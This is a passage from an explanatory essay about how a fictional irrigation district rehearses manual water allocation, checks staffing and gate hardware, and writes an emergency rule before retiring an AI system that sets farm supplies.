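The readers would probably have missed the out-of-date crop list, because each of those records agreed with the material it cited. The mistake was in the crop list, and it came to light because a grower knew what she had planted.

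### Rehearsing while the system still runs

The board should find out whether it can do the work before the district switches the system off, because good records are of little use if it can't. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback an organisation has documented but not resourced is not a control. A fallback needs people who are available to take over, know how to do the job without the AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability.

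The rehearsal begins with 200 old decisions, including some from the days around a storm and a pump failure. The district gives its staff the inputs and the recorded rules but hides the results. Two people work out each supply separately. If they agree with each other but not with the system, something is probably missing from the record. If they disagree with each other, one of them may have made a mistake or the rule may be unclear. The rehearsal tests whether people can continue from the record, so a match doesn't prove that the system was right.

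Suppose the staff come within 5 per cent of the system's figure in 172 cases. Of the other 28, 11 turn out to be arithmetic errors. Another nine come from days before a thunderstorm, when the system had held water back although no recorded rule mentioned storms. Nobody can explain the last eight. Because the system is still running, the staff can rerun the nine cases with the storm removed from the forecast, and the supplies return to normal. They write down a storm rule, date it and mark it as their own finding. They also rerun the eight unexplained cases 20 times each, and the answers vary so much that the original ones were probably due to chance.

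For the next two weeks the staff decide the following day's supplies before they see the system's answers, which still control the gates. They need about three minutes for each farm, or 20 hours for all 400. Orders close at 6 p.m. and the gates move at midnight, so the district needs four people on 300 evenings a year, but it has only one. A spreadsheet would save time, but the old way of working might save more. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that organisations also keep information on the process that an automated system replaces. An old manual shows that people in this district used to set supplies once a week. At that pace the board would make about 17,000 decisions a year, which it could accept in most weeks.

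The staff will also be out of practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and otherwise needs 40 supervised hours before returning. The district could similarly require each staff member to decide one full day's supplies by hand every month.

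The district can't wait until the need arises to train people. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation loses a tenth of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have enough throughout, it must start with about 37 per cent more than it needs. At the same rates, if each period were a month and the district needed ten trained people, it would have to start with 14.

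Such people may be hard to find. Tempest's *The retiring operator taking the plant with him* reports that the American Water Works Association's 2025 benchmarking survey found that 21 per cent of utility employees could retire within five years. The staff who remember sharing out water by hand are likely to be among them.

Finally, for one day, the district disconnects the system from the east branch, and a crew works the gates. Some real districts never stopped doing this. *Why Zanjeros Are Fundamental to the Imperial Irrigation District's Operations*, an interview about a Californian district that serves half a million acres, describes automated major canals and thousands of field gates that staff still move by hand. In the invented district, the crew finds that nine of the 80 handwheels have seized up and that the soil sensors send their readings only to the supplier's server, under a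 contract that ends with the system. Neither problem appears in any of the 360,000 records, because no decision had depended on a handwheel or on who owned the readings.

The district repairs the wheels, pays the supplier for two more years of sensor readings and repeats the trial on the other branches before it sets a date for the switch-off. The board also writes a one-page emergency rule in case the system fails sooner, and posts it at the pumping stations. Under the rule, orchards get their minimum supply, every other farm gets half its order, and the crews adjust the gates once a week until the board has a better plan.
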